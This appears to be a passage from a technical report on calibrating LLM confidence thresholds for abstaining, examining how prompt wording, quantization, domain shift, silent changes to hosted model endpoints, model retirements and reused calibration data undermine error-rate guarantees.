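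### A new prompt

Salem and colleagues compared a default prompt with a formally worded one and one with an instruction to reason step by step. They applied the default prompt's threshold to the other two, then chose a new threshold for each. The table shows the percentage of questions answered and the percentage of those answers that were wrong.

| Model | Prompt | Old threshold: answered | Wrong | New threshold: answered | Wrong |
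|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Default | 86.9 | 7.3 | 86.9 | 7.3 |
| | Reasoning | 67.4 | 20.3 | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| | Formal | 90.0 | 7.8 | 90.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Default | 72.9 | 7.7 | 72.9 | 7.7 |
| | Reasoning | 52.5 | 4.3 | 64.0 | 7.5 |
| | Formal | 81.2 | 9.9 | 76.0 | 7.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Default | 52.1 | 7.3 | 52.1 | 7.3 |
| | Reasoning | 35.4 | 4.8 | 46.0 | 7.1 |
| | Formal | 50.4 | 6.2 | 59.9 | 7.3 |

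With the reasoning prompt, Qwen's stale threshold let through errors at twice the permitted rate. Recalibration brought the risk back to 6.7 percent, but the system then answered only 36 percent of the questions. The formal wording hardly affected Qwen.

Salem and colleagues attribute the jump in risk to higher uncertainty scores. They argue that the reasoning prompt spreads the model's probability more widely, which makes a threshold from the default prompt too permissive. Higher scores can explain the drop in participation but not the rise in errors. Out of 1,000 questions, Qwen answered 869 with the default prompt and got about 63 wrong. With the reasoning prompt and the same threshold, it answered 674 and got about 137 wrong. If the reasoning prompt had raised every score but kept the same answers in the same order of confidence, those 674 answers would have been the lowest-scoring of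 the original 869 and could have included at most the same 63 or so errors.

The prompt must therefore have changed how the score relates to correctness. Either Qwen gave more wrong answers, or more of its wrong answers received low uncertainty scores. Salem and colleagues do not report the accuracy for each prompt, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The problem was in the 314 of the 674 answers that the new threshold dropped, of which about 113, or 36 percent, were wrong.

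They also say that the model spreads its probability over several reasoning steps before it gives an answer. But the score uses only the probabilities of the four options, rescaled to sum to one, so probability on other words doesn't affect it. Alternatively, the software may read the option probabilities straight after the prompt, before the model has done the reasoning the prompt asks for. The score would then measure a first guess, much like the opening-token confidence that was misleading after reinforcement learning.

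The same prompt had the opposite effect on Llama and Gemma, lowering risk at the old threshold to below 5 percent. Llama's participation also fell, from 72.9 to 52.5 percent. Salem and colleagues attribute the lower risk to reasoning having moved probability towards the correct option, but that should have raised participation. A general loss of confidence that left the ranking mostly intact, like the halved logits in the earlier example, fits the results better. Even after recalibration, both models answered fewer questions than with the default prompt at about the same risk.

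The formal wording also raised Llama's average risk, to 9.9 percent, which is within the limit but leaves no margin. In another of their tests, Qwen had the same average risk, and 47 percent of trials were over the limit. An operator can't tell from reading a new prompt whether it will make a threshold too loose or too strict, because one rewording made Qwen's too loose and the other two models' too strict.

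Other additions to the prompt can make the score worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested 19 ways of computing an uncertainty score. They told the open model Llama-3-8B to be confident and avoid hesitation, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a similar instruction. This worsened the ranking, particularly for scores based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Scores that compare several sampled answers held up better. Typing errors and earlier turns of conversation had little effect on most methods, but the measure used here covers only ranking, which could have stayed the same even if the scores moved past a fixed threshold.

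### Lower precision

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values and a 4-bit number only 16. The software spreads those 16 values over the range of each small block of weights. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for a model with 8 billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. Rounding changes each weight slightly, and these errors carry through the network into the logits.

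Salem and colleagues ran each model in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit form. The table shows the two extremes, in percent.

| Model | Precision | Accuracy on all questions | Answered | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16-bit | 87.4 | 84.9 | 7.0 |
| | 4-bit | 84.6 | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16-bit | 82.4 | 69.5 | 6.7 |
| | 4-bit | 79.3 | 61.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16-bit | 77.7 | 29.4 | 5.4 |
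| | 4-bit | 74.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 |

Average risk stayed below 10 percent everywhere because Salem and colleagues recalibrated each model at each precision. They never applied a 16-bit threshold to a 4-bit model, so the experiment does not show that an old threshold still works after quantization. They recommend recalibrating whenever the precision changes.

Gemma's accuracy fell by less than 4 points, but the share of questions it answered fell by four fifths. Salem and colleagues say that 4-bit weights made Gemma less certain, so it abstained on more questions. But a new threshold compensates for a uniform loss of certainty, so either the ranking among Gemma's most confident answers must have become worse or errors among them must have become more common.

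The average risk of 2.5 percent is also less reassuring than it looks, because Gemma's risk exceeded 10 percent in 15 percent of the 4-bit trials. These trials alone contribute at least 1.5 of the 2.5 percentage points. In many of the other trials, the system probably made no errors because it answered nothing. Participation of 5.8 percent corresponds to about 34 answers in a calibration half of 586, close to the minimum of 29 that can pass.

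#### A stale threshold at another precision or temperature

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, did test stale thresholds, using prediction sets. They ran eight small models on four question sets at three precisions and four temperatures, which makes 12 configurations. (As in temperature scaling, the temperature divides the logits.)

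One comparison used MMLU-Pro, a hard exam benchmark, with the models in 4-bit form at a temperature of 0.5. A threshold set in that configuration gave 90.2 percent coverage against a target of 90 percent. Thresholds from the other 11 configurations gave 63.9 percent on average and 50.8 percent in the worst case.

Only two of those 11 configurations share the temperature of 0.5 and differ in precision alone. The other nine differ in temperature, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles every logit, so the average loss mostly reflects temperature changes. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that the failures were concentrated at low temperatures and that coarse quantization made them worse. The same type of mismatch reduced coverage a lot in one setting and a little in another, and in some it raised coverage above the target.

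A change of temperature is easier to correct for than a change of precision. For single-letter answers, an operator who has stored the logits of the options can divide them by the new temperature and recompute every score without running the model. After a change of precision, the operator has to run all the calibration questions again.

An operator who does not know which configuration will handle a question can set a threshold for each configuration and use the largest for all of them. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that coverage then stays at or above the target in every configuration, though the prediction sets become larger. The proof does not apply to selective risk, because a stricter threshold can sometimes raise the error rate among the answers that pass.

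#### How much confidence moves

An early study, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024), converted models to 4 bits and compared their probabilities before and after on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text. LLaMA-7B's average probability for the true option fell from 56.8 to 53.7 percent, while its average confidence in its own choice barely changed, from 96.8 to 96.5 percent. The probabilities shifted most on questions where the original model had been unsure. A strict abstention threshold is set at a high confidence, so it may be less affected than the cut-off for a prediction set, which is usually a low probability.

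Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found only small changes in average confidence for most combinations of five models and five datasets. In 4-bit form, however, Llama-2-7B lost 13 percent of its average confidence on a test of toxic comments, and Mistral-7B lost 10 percent on HellaSwag. Calibration error rose in some cases and fell in others. They conclude that the effect is generally minor and no reason to avoid quantization. But if a model's confidence on a question fell by 13 percent, from 0.95 to 0.83, a system with a fixed threshold of 0.90 would stop answering that question. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that uncertainty scores for Alibaba's Qwen3 models were mildly worse after quantization, more noticeably in the smaller models.

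Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, compared 4-bit and full-precision versions of eight models on nine datasets, for 72 combinations. With NF4, a common 4-bit format, the 4-bit version had worse accuracy in 85 percent of combinations and worse calibration error in 67 percent. With GPTQ, another method, the figures were 76 and 58 percent when Wikipedia text was used to guide its rounding. These percentages count every worsening equally, whatever its size.

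Yang and colleagues also prove that quantization leaves the model's answer unchanged if every option's logit moves by less than half the gap between the top two. The model's confidence can still cross an abstention threshold, however. With two options and a gap of 2, the confidence is 0.88. If each logit moves by less than 1, the gap can end up anywhere between 0 and 4, and the confidence anywhere between 0.50 and 0.98. A threshold of 0.90 would therefore accept the same answer in some cases and reject it in others.

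GPTQ needs sample texts to choose roundings that change each layer's output as little as possible. Engineers also call these texts calibration data, but the texts are unlabeled and are not used to set a threshold. Yang and colleagues propose including questions on which the full-precision model was unsure. The mixture that best preserved decisions about whether a question is answerable was not the best for ordinary multiple-choice questions. With two of their mixtures, accuracy was still worse than at full precision in 79 and 81 percent of combinations, so the choice of texts does not remove the need to recalibrate.

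A stable ranking doesn't make an old threshold safe either. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and compressed to about 5 bits. Four subjects had the same order by AUROC at both precisions: arts, history, geography, science. Cacioli calls the AUROC profile perfectly stable, but the values moved by up to 0.04. With 581 to 956 questions per subject, each value has a standard error of about 0.02, so much of the movement may be noise. The matching order is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because four subjects have only 24 possible orders. On a different measure, which divides the quality of the model's confidence by its skill at the task, the order of the subjects at one precision was unrelated to their order at the other.

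### A new question domain

A threshold calibrated on easy questions can be far too permissive on hard ones. Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen on easy ARC questions and tested it on hard ones. They first used Qwen's own uncertainty score to define "easy" and "hard", so the threshold rejected every hard question almost by definition. When they repeated the test using another model's score to define difficulty, Qwen answered some of the hard questions and got 23.3 percent of those wrong.

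Easy questions give too little information about where errors begin. In the first version, Qwen's error rate was 0.8 percent when it answered all the easy questions, so even the most permissive threshold passed the test. A threshold set on hard questions was too strict in that version and made the system decline every easy question.

Even a moderate change in the mix of question difficulty often caused Qwen to exceed the risk limit. When the calibration data had equal thirds of easy, medium and hard questions and half of the test questions were hard, it exceeded the limit in 47 percent of trials. When difficulty was taken from another model, the figure was 31 percent. Separate thresholds for each difficulty level reduced these figures to 0 and 2 percent, but taking difficulty from another model requires running that model on every question.

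#### How many labels a new domain needs

Salem and colleagues then moved from MMLU-Pro to ARC Challenge. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options instead of four, which changes what a confidence value means. Suppose the model prefers its top option 27 to 1 over each of the others. Its confidence is 27/36, or 0.75, with ten options, and 27/30, or 0.90, with four.

The table shows what share of ARC questions Llama answered, in percent, depending on how many labelled ARC questions were available.

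| Threshold set with | 0 labels | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro only | 28.8 | 28.8 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, reweighted to resemble ARC | 37.8 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 37.7 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| MMLU-Pro and ARC labels pooled | 28.8 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 35.8 | 38.6 | 41.7 |
| ARC labels only | 0 | 0 | 27.7 | 55.9 | 68.2 | 70.4 |

The MMLU-Pro threshold is strict and let through only 9.1 percent of Llama's answers on MMLU-Pro. On the easier ARC questions, it makes the system decline many that it could answer. Reweighting the old examples, as in weighted conformal prediction, helps a little. Setting a new threshold with 250 ARC labels lets Llama answer almost as many questions as calibrating on half of ARC, which let it answer 69.5 percent.

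A threshold needs at least 29 answers without an error to pass, so 25 labels are too few. Even if all 25 answers are right, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate is still 11.3 percent.

With 50 labels, a threshold can pass only if it admits at least 58 percent of the calibration questions. Average participation was only 27.7 percent, so the search probably found a threshold in fewer than half of the trials. Even this result is optimistic because Salem and colleagues did not adjust δ for the search. Dividing δ among 100 candidates would raise the minimum to 73 accepted answers, so no threshold could pass with 50 labels.

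Salem and colleagues write that pooling old and new examples does not beat using only the new ones. Their table supports this for 100 or more labels, but with 25 or 50, pooling lets the system answer more questions. That result has no guarantee, because the pooled examples are not exchangeable with ARC questions. The table reports only participation, so the error rate of the transferred thresholds is unknown.

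Qwen and Gemma answered no questions with the MMLU-Pro threshold. Salem and colleagues suggest that the scores shifted more for these models. A simpler explanation is that both get more than 56 percent of MMLU-Pro wrong and no threshold could be certified for either on that benchmark, so there was none to transfer.

The calibration labels have to be accurate. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5 percent of them at random, Qwen's participation on ARC fell from 84.9 to 56.6 percent, and with 10 percent flipped it fell to 8.5 percent. At that rate, even a model that was always right would appear to be wrong 10 percent of the time. If an operator uses an automatic judge to grade a new domain, the judge's mistakes may therefore greatly reduce participation. Random flips make the threshold stricter, but a judge that tends to accept wrong answers would make it looser.

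#### Free-form questions

In a second transfer, from Natural Questions (questions people typed into a search engine) to TriviaQA, the system answered nothing, whichever of the four methods set the threshold. It also answered nothing when Salem and colleagues set the threshold with 500 labels from TriviaQA itself, which involves no transfer. They conclude that open-ended question sets are incompatible for threshold transfer, but the result is better explained by the models or their scores on TriviaQA. Xie and colleagues found that an untuned Qwen3-4B could answer about 20 percent of TriviaQA within a 10 percent error limit, though they used a different score and no margin for sampling error.

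Bakman and colleagues provide better evidence on free-form questions, because their scores could be used within TriviaQA. They set each threshold to flag a chosen share of the wrong answers, then measured how far the share flagged in the test was from that target. They averaged this gap over all targets from 0 to 100 percent, with 500 calibration and 1,000 test questions in each of five runs. For Llama-3-8B tested on TriviaQA, the gap averaged over the 19 methods was 4.7 points with a threshold from TriviaQA, 6.9 points with one from Natural Questions and 15.3 points with one from the mathematics problems of GSM8K.

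The choice of score made a large difference. The table shows the gap for some of the methods on Llama-3-8B, in points.

| Uncertainty score | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average logprob | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| MARS (average logprob weighted by each token's importance) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 7.7 |
| Semantic entropy (disagreement in meaning between sampled answers) | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
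| Probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Confidence stated in words | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

The second-to-last row shows that a good result in one domain can reveal little about another. Within TriviaQA, the model's judgement of its own answers gave as accurate a threshold as semantic entropy did, but the gap was more than three times as large when the calibration data were mathematics problems. They could test only 16 of the methods on GPT-4o-mini. The average gaps there were 6.9, 6.7 and 10.9 points, so moving from Natural Questions to TriviaQA did not widen the gap on average. Four methods, including MARS and semantic entropy, stayed within 10 points in every setting on both models.

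These gaps are absolute values, so they do not show whether the threshold flagged too many answers or too few. If the target was to catch 80 percent of wrong answers and the system caught 65 percent, 35 of every 100 wrong answers would reach users instead of 20.

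## Hosted models that change without notice

An operator who rents a model often doesn't know when it has changed, unlike the researchers in the earlier tests, who changed it themselves. The operator sends questions to an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves a named model, and gets back answers and sometimes logprobs. The provider can replace the weights, lower the numerical precision or rewrite the hidden instructions without changing the model's name, which leaves the operator using a threshold set for the old version.

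Providers have ordinary reasons to change a hosted model without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) mentions new hardware, faster software, fixes for prompts that bypass a model's safety training, and quantized versions that cost less to run. Other changes are accidents or sabotage. Three times in 2025, someone altered the instructions of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) adds the case of infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded its Claude models' answers for weeks in 2025 and at their peak affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

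### Detecting a change from a single token

The 2025 method, logprob tracking, sends the model the letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the logprobs of the most likely tokens. The prompt does not have to resemble the operator's questions, because fine-tuning or rounding usually changes all the weights, which shifts the probabilities for almost any input.

Logprobs also vary slightly between identical requests. The provider processes each request in a batch with other users' requests, which affects the arithmetic, and may send the next one to a different processor. A single changed value therefore doesn't show that the model has changed, so the method compares averages from two periods.

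Suppose an operator has four replies from last week and four from this week, and each reply lists the same two tokens.

| Token | Logprobs last week | Average | Logprobs this week | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.10, −0.11, −0.11, −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.18, −0.19, −0.19, −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Second | −2.46, −2.48, −2.48, −2.50 | −2.48 | −1.98, −2.00, −2.00, −2.02 | −2.00 |

The test statistic S is the average distance between the two columns of averages:

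S = (0.08 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.28

The operator uses a permutation test to judge whether 0.28 is large. If the model has not changed, the labels "last week" and "this week" on the eight replies are arbitrary. There are 70 ways to split eight replies into two groups of four. Only the actual split and its mirror image give an S as large as 0.28, and swapping one reply from each week halves it. The chance of a value this large without a change is therefore 2/70, or 2.9 percent, below the usual 5 percent limit.

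Chauvin and colleagues used ten replies from each period. The twenty replies can be split into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, so the software tries a random sample of these splits. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the software gives it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.

### The benchmark of altered models

The test used 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, 290 in all. Some were fine-tuned, either in full or with LoRA, on 1 to 512 examples of real conversations, one example per update. Others had weights deleted, from about one in a thousand to all of them, or random noise added.

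They compared logprob tracking with two methods that use only the text of the replies. One asks 100 multiple-choice questions in abstract algebra and compares the accuracy on each question. The other, model equality testing, compares the wording of 50-token replies to 25 prompts. The AUROC is the probability that S, or the equivalent statistic for the other methods, is larger when the original is compared with an altered version than when it is compared with itself. The costs assume hourly sampling at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

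| Method | AUROC | 95 percent interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so cost is the clearer advantage over the algebra questions. The 14 cents pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten replies after a change takes ten hours. Longer prompts hardly helped. The longest of the 16 tested, at 33 tokens, raised the AUROC by about one point.

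The averages also depend on which alterations the benchmark contains. Logprob tracking is much more sensitive to small changes than the other methods. It kept an AUROC of about 0.9 or better when only one weight in 1,024 was missing. The algebra questions reached that level only when about one weight in 16 was missing, and model equality testing only when half were.

LoRA updates were hard for all three methods to detect. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as one step of full fine-tuning, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as a single full step. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the update's low rank, which lets it capture only part of a full update. Another likely reason is that a LoRA update starts at zero and, at their learning rate of one millionth, stays near zero for many steps.

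A LoRA update large enough to ruin a threshold would probably still be noticed, because it would also shift the reply to the prompt "x". Shihab and colleagues measured large coverage losses after LoRA fine-tuning on each task for about 940 training steps of 32 examples. The benchmark has no LoRA update of that size.

### Four months of monitoring

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, collecting over 1.7 million responses. They had no way to confirm when a model had changed, so they chose a cautious rule. They compared each window of 24 samples with the next and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

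An S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The example above, with an S of 0.28, would not have counted. The field results therefore provide little evidence about small changes, and the AUROC of 0.915 does not apply to the rule that produced those results.

The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, an endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for one year.

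| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
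| All ten | 0.86 | 37 | 189 | 42.8 |

Several of these rates are based on very little data. DeepSeek's rate of zero comes from about five weeks of data on one endpoint. OpenAI's rate of zero is more informative, but if changes arrive at random, a true rate of 0.43 changes per endpoint per year would produce no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years about one time in twenty. Two of the 37 changes appear twice because the provider offered the same model on a free and a paid endpoint.

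Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the endpoints served such models, but this explains only part of the difference. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.3 a year, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5, or about 1.1 a year. An operator who rents an open model because its weights are public and fixed may therefore face more changes than one who rents a closed model, since the provider may be running a different version or different software.

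In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Because no provider confirmed any of the changes, the share of false alarms is unknown.

### What an alarm says about a threshold

An alarm shows that the outputs changed, but not that the error rate among answered questions has risen, because the reply to "x" can't be right or wrong. On the Chutes endpoint for one open model, the listed tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. A confidence threshold could have kept working after that change. The method can also detect a single step of full fine-tuning, though one step would rarely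 change enough scores to matter.

An update can also make a threshold unsafe without triggering the alarm. Suppose it raises a wrong answer's probability from 0.85 to 0.92, past a threshold of 0.90, and shrinks the probabilities of all the alternatives by the same factor. If the probabilities in the reply to "x" changed in the same way and the endpoint listed 20 tokens, S would be about 0.6, too small to trigger an alarm under the rule used in the field. An operator who lowered the alarm's cutoff would catch more such shifts but would have to investigate more harmless ones.

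Some changes also leave the first token the same. A provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the end-of-reply token more likely. The reply to "x" would begin as before, but the average logprob of a long answer, a common confidence score, could change. A dishonest provider could also recognise the monitoring prompt and answer it with the old model.

The algebra questions cost far more but measure accuracy, which is closer to what an abstention system needs. An operator could run the cheap test continuously and rerun graded questions only after an alarm.

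### Interfaces that return no logprobs

Without logprobs, the operator sees only which token the model chose. It usually carries little information because small changes in probability rarely alter the choice. The 2026 method addresses this by using border inputs, prompts for which the two most likely tokens are almost tied.

Sampling a prompt whose two leading tokens are tied detects updates best at a low temperature, because dividing the logits by a small number magnifies the differences between them. At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens with equal logits each come up half the time. If an update raises one logit by 0.02, the odds become e^(0.02/0.01), about 7.4 to 1, and the model chooses that token 88 percent of the time. If the leading token's logit is instead ahead by 1, the odds are about e^100 to 1 both before and after the update, so the output does not change. Chauvin and colleagues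 prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal of an update grows without limit for tied tokens (for almost any direction in which the weights might change) and vanishes when one token leads.

To find such prompts, they send many short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keep those that get more than one answer. Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and the variation between identical requests create enough of them. For each border input, they collect 50 replies as a reference. Each later check takes three replies to each of five border inputs and measures how far the mix of answers has moved from the reference. One prompt would not be enough, because an unchanged model that splits evenly between two tokens gives three identical replies a quarter of the time, which would look like a change. This would happen on all five prompts only about once in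 1,000 checks.

On altered versions of nine open models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.9 with a full check every hour, at $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, rerun at a temperature of zero, reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified lasting changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, a higher rate than in the earlier study. But the two studies used different endpoints and different rules for what counts as a change, and this rate is based on only eight changes.

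The trial also included a change that the provider had documented, which the earlier trial lacked. According to its public changelog, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January 2026. An operator who had not read the changelog would have kept applying the first model's threshold to the second model's scores.

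### When an upgrade removes the score

A threshold on token probabilities works only if the model's interface returns them. Chauvin and colleagues tried 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23 percent) returned log probabilities. Most gave 20 per token, xAI gave 8 and some gave 5. The models included xAI's, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open ones, such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

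OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprobs setting from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, two of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models, do not support "none", so they cannot return logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support it, so an operator can apparently still get logprobs from them by turning reasoning off. The logprobs would then come from a model answering without reasoning, which may get more questions wrong. The guide does not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI announced in November 2026 in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

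An operator who upgrades from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6 Astra therefore loses the score itself, and recalibration cannot restore it. The operator could instead score the agreement between several sampled answers, but the system would have to generate several answers to every question, and the new score would need its own threshold.

The border-input method is also hard to use on such models because the same rule makes developers remove the temperature setting, so they cannot request a temperature of zero. Separately, the method failed on two endpoints at Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, because the model's first token appears in the reasoning text, which the provider hid.

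### Pinned versions and retirement dates

An operator can reduce the risk of unannounced changes by requesting a pinned version, or snapshot, which often has a date in its name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, snapshots keep performance and behaviour consistent. But in September 2026 the page listed only the undated name "gpt-6-astra", so an operator could not tell from the name which version was answering. No changes were detected on OpenAI's endpoints in 2025, which suggests that its versions were stable then, or at least did not change greatly.

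Pinned versions also expire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but it may give only two weeks for previews. It makes exceptions to these periods for safety or legal compliance. It emails affected customers and publishes the shutdown date in a machine-readable field.

OpenAI has given shorter notice in at least one important case. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down the pinned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later, and recommended GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. That is half the stated minimum, unless OpenAI counts these models as specialised variants. OpenAI advises customers to compare outputs, latency and cost before they switch. This comparison omits the relation between scores and errors, which matters most for an abstention system.

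Operators with fine-tuned models have less time. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 shut down with the base model on 14 January, and from 6 January existing customers can no longer start fine-tuning jobs on OpenAI's self-service platform. These operators may have to replace their fine-tuned model with an ordinary one and set a new threshold.

Other hosts set their own dates for the same model. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 8 September 2027 as the earliest end of service on Amazon Bedrock, with a phase-out of at least six months.

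Operators can't learn from any of these notices how the scores will change. OpenAI does warn about score changes in its moderation service, which rates text and images from 0 to 1 in categories such as violence and harassment. A website might send everything above 0.8 for violence to a human reviewer, much as an abstention system hands off questions that score below its threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI still warned in its moderation guide that custom policies based on these scores "may need recalibration over time" because it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model. The model name in the guide, "omni-moderation-latest", does not identify a fixed version.

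Using a numbered version protected thresholds only temporarily. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company announced in April 2025 that it would retire text-moderation-007, and it shut the model down that October, with omni-moderation as the replacement. A website that had based its thresholds on the old model's scores had six months to set new ones.

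## Reusing old calibration data for each new model version

An operator whose model changes every month has to set twelve thresholds a year. At 200 new labelled questions per threshold, that takes 2,400 a year, and free-form answers need grading every time. To save labels, the operator can keep the same questions, keep the old model's graded answers, or keep the old model and label a few new cases, but each option has a statistical drawback.

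### One set of questions for twelve releases

Calibration replay rescores stored questions after each round of fine-tuning. This gives a valid threshold for each release taken alone, but the guarantee does not cover all the releases together. With δ at 0.05, each release has up to a 5 percent chance of getting a threshold whose true error rate is over the limit, because the calibration questions happened to make the model look more accurate than it is. The union bound adds up these chances, so over twelve releases the chance of at least one such failure could be as high as 60 percent.

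That figure is an upper limit. If the twelve failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be 46 percent. If the twelve versions were nearly identical and the operator tested them all on the same questions, they would fail together or not at all, and the chance would stay near 5 percent. But a failure would last all year, because an unusually easy set of questions makes every version look more reliable than it is. With new questions each month, a failure would probably last only until the next release.

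To be 95 percent confident that all twelve thresholds hold, the operator can divide δ by twelve. This raises the minimum number of error-free answers for a 10 percent limit from 29 to 53. The table also shows two more demanding cases and the number of labelled questions needed if the system answers one question in five.

| Plan | Tests that share δ | Error-free answers needed | Labelled questions |
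|---|---|---|---|
| One release, threshold fixed in advance | 1 | 29 | 145 |
| Twelve releases, thresholds fixed in advance | 12 | 53 | 265 |
| Twelve releases, eight candidate thresholds each | 96 | 72 | 360 |
| Twelve releases, each shaped by earlier results | 4,095 | 108 | 540 |

The minimum sample size grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of tests. More tests also reduce the number of errors allowed. Among 100 accepted answers, the bound allows four errors for a single release but only two when twelve releases share δ.

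Prediction sets that guarantee coverage only on average need no such correction. If every release has an expected coverage of at least 90 percent, so does the average over twelve releases, even if all of them reuse the same questions. The correction is necessary only to guarantee that every release reaches its target.

### Calibration results that shape the next version

Dividing δ by twelve is enough if the developer would have built the same twelve versions regardless of the calibration results. The operator has to count every candidate tested on the stored questions, not only the versions that reach users. Suppose a developer trains twelve candidates, all with a true error rate just over 10 percent, and releases whichever gets 29 accepted answers in a row right. Each has about a 4.7 percent chance of passing, so if their results are independent, at least one passes 44 percent of the time.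 *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem: choosing the boldest candidate that still looks safe favours estimates that understate the risk.

A developer may also use one result to decide what to build next. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, studied this for medical software, where good test data are scarce and the US Food and Drug Administration was considering how developers could update approved products. In their setting, the developer learns only whether each version passed. There is one possible first version and two possible second versions, one built after a pass and one after a failure. The number doubles with each release, reaching 2,048 possible twelfth versions, for a total of 4,095 possible tests. Dividing δ among all of them keeps the guarantee whichever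 path the developer takes, and gives the 108 in the table.

Most of those versions will never exist, so Feng and colleagues look for corrections that need fewer answers. One is to recycle δ. When a version passes, its share of δ goes to the next one. A developer who expects every version to pass can give the whole 5 percent to the first test and carry it forward each time, which brings the minimum back to 29 answers. After the first failure, however, no δ is left for testing later versions. Another correction relies on successive versions sharing most of their training data and tending to make the same mistakes. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, these procedures kept the rate of wrong approvals under control and approved many more useful updates than dividing δ equally.

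The count of 4,095 assumes that the developer sees only pass or fail. A developer who reads the questions the model got wrong and improves it on those topics is using far more information, so this correction is no longer valid.

### Calibration questions in the training data

Calibration questions that leak into the training data do more direct damage, because the model then gives them uncertainty scores that are too low. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) states that whenever a scoring function is fitted to its own calibration data, its scores are no longer exchangeable and the prediction sets tend to contain the right answer too rarely.

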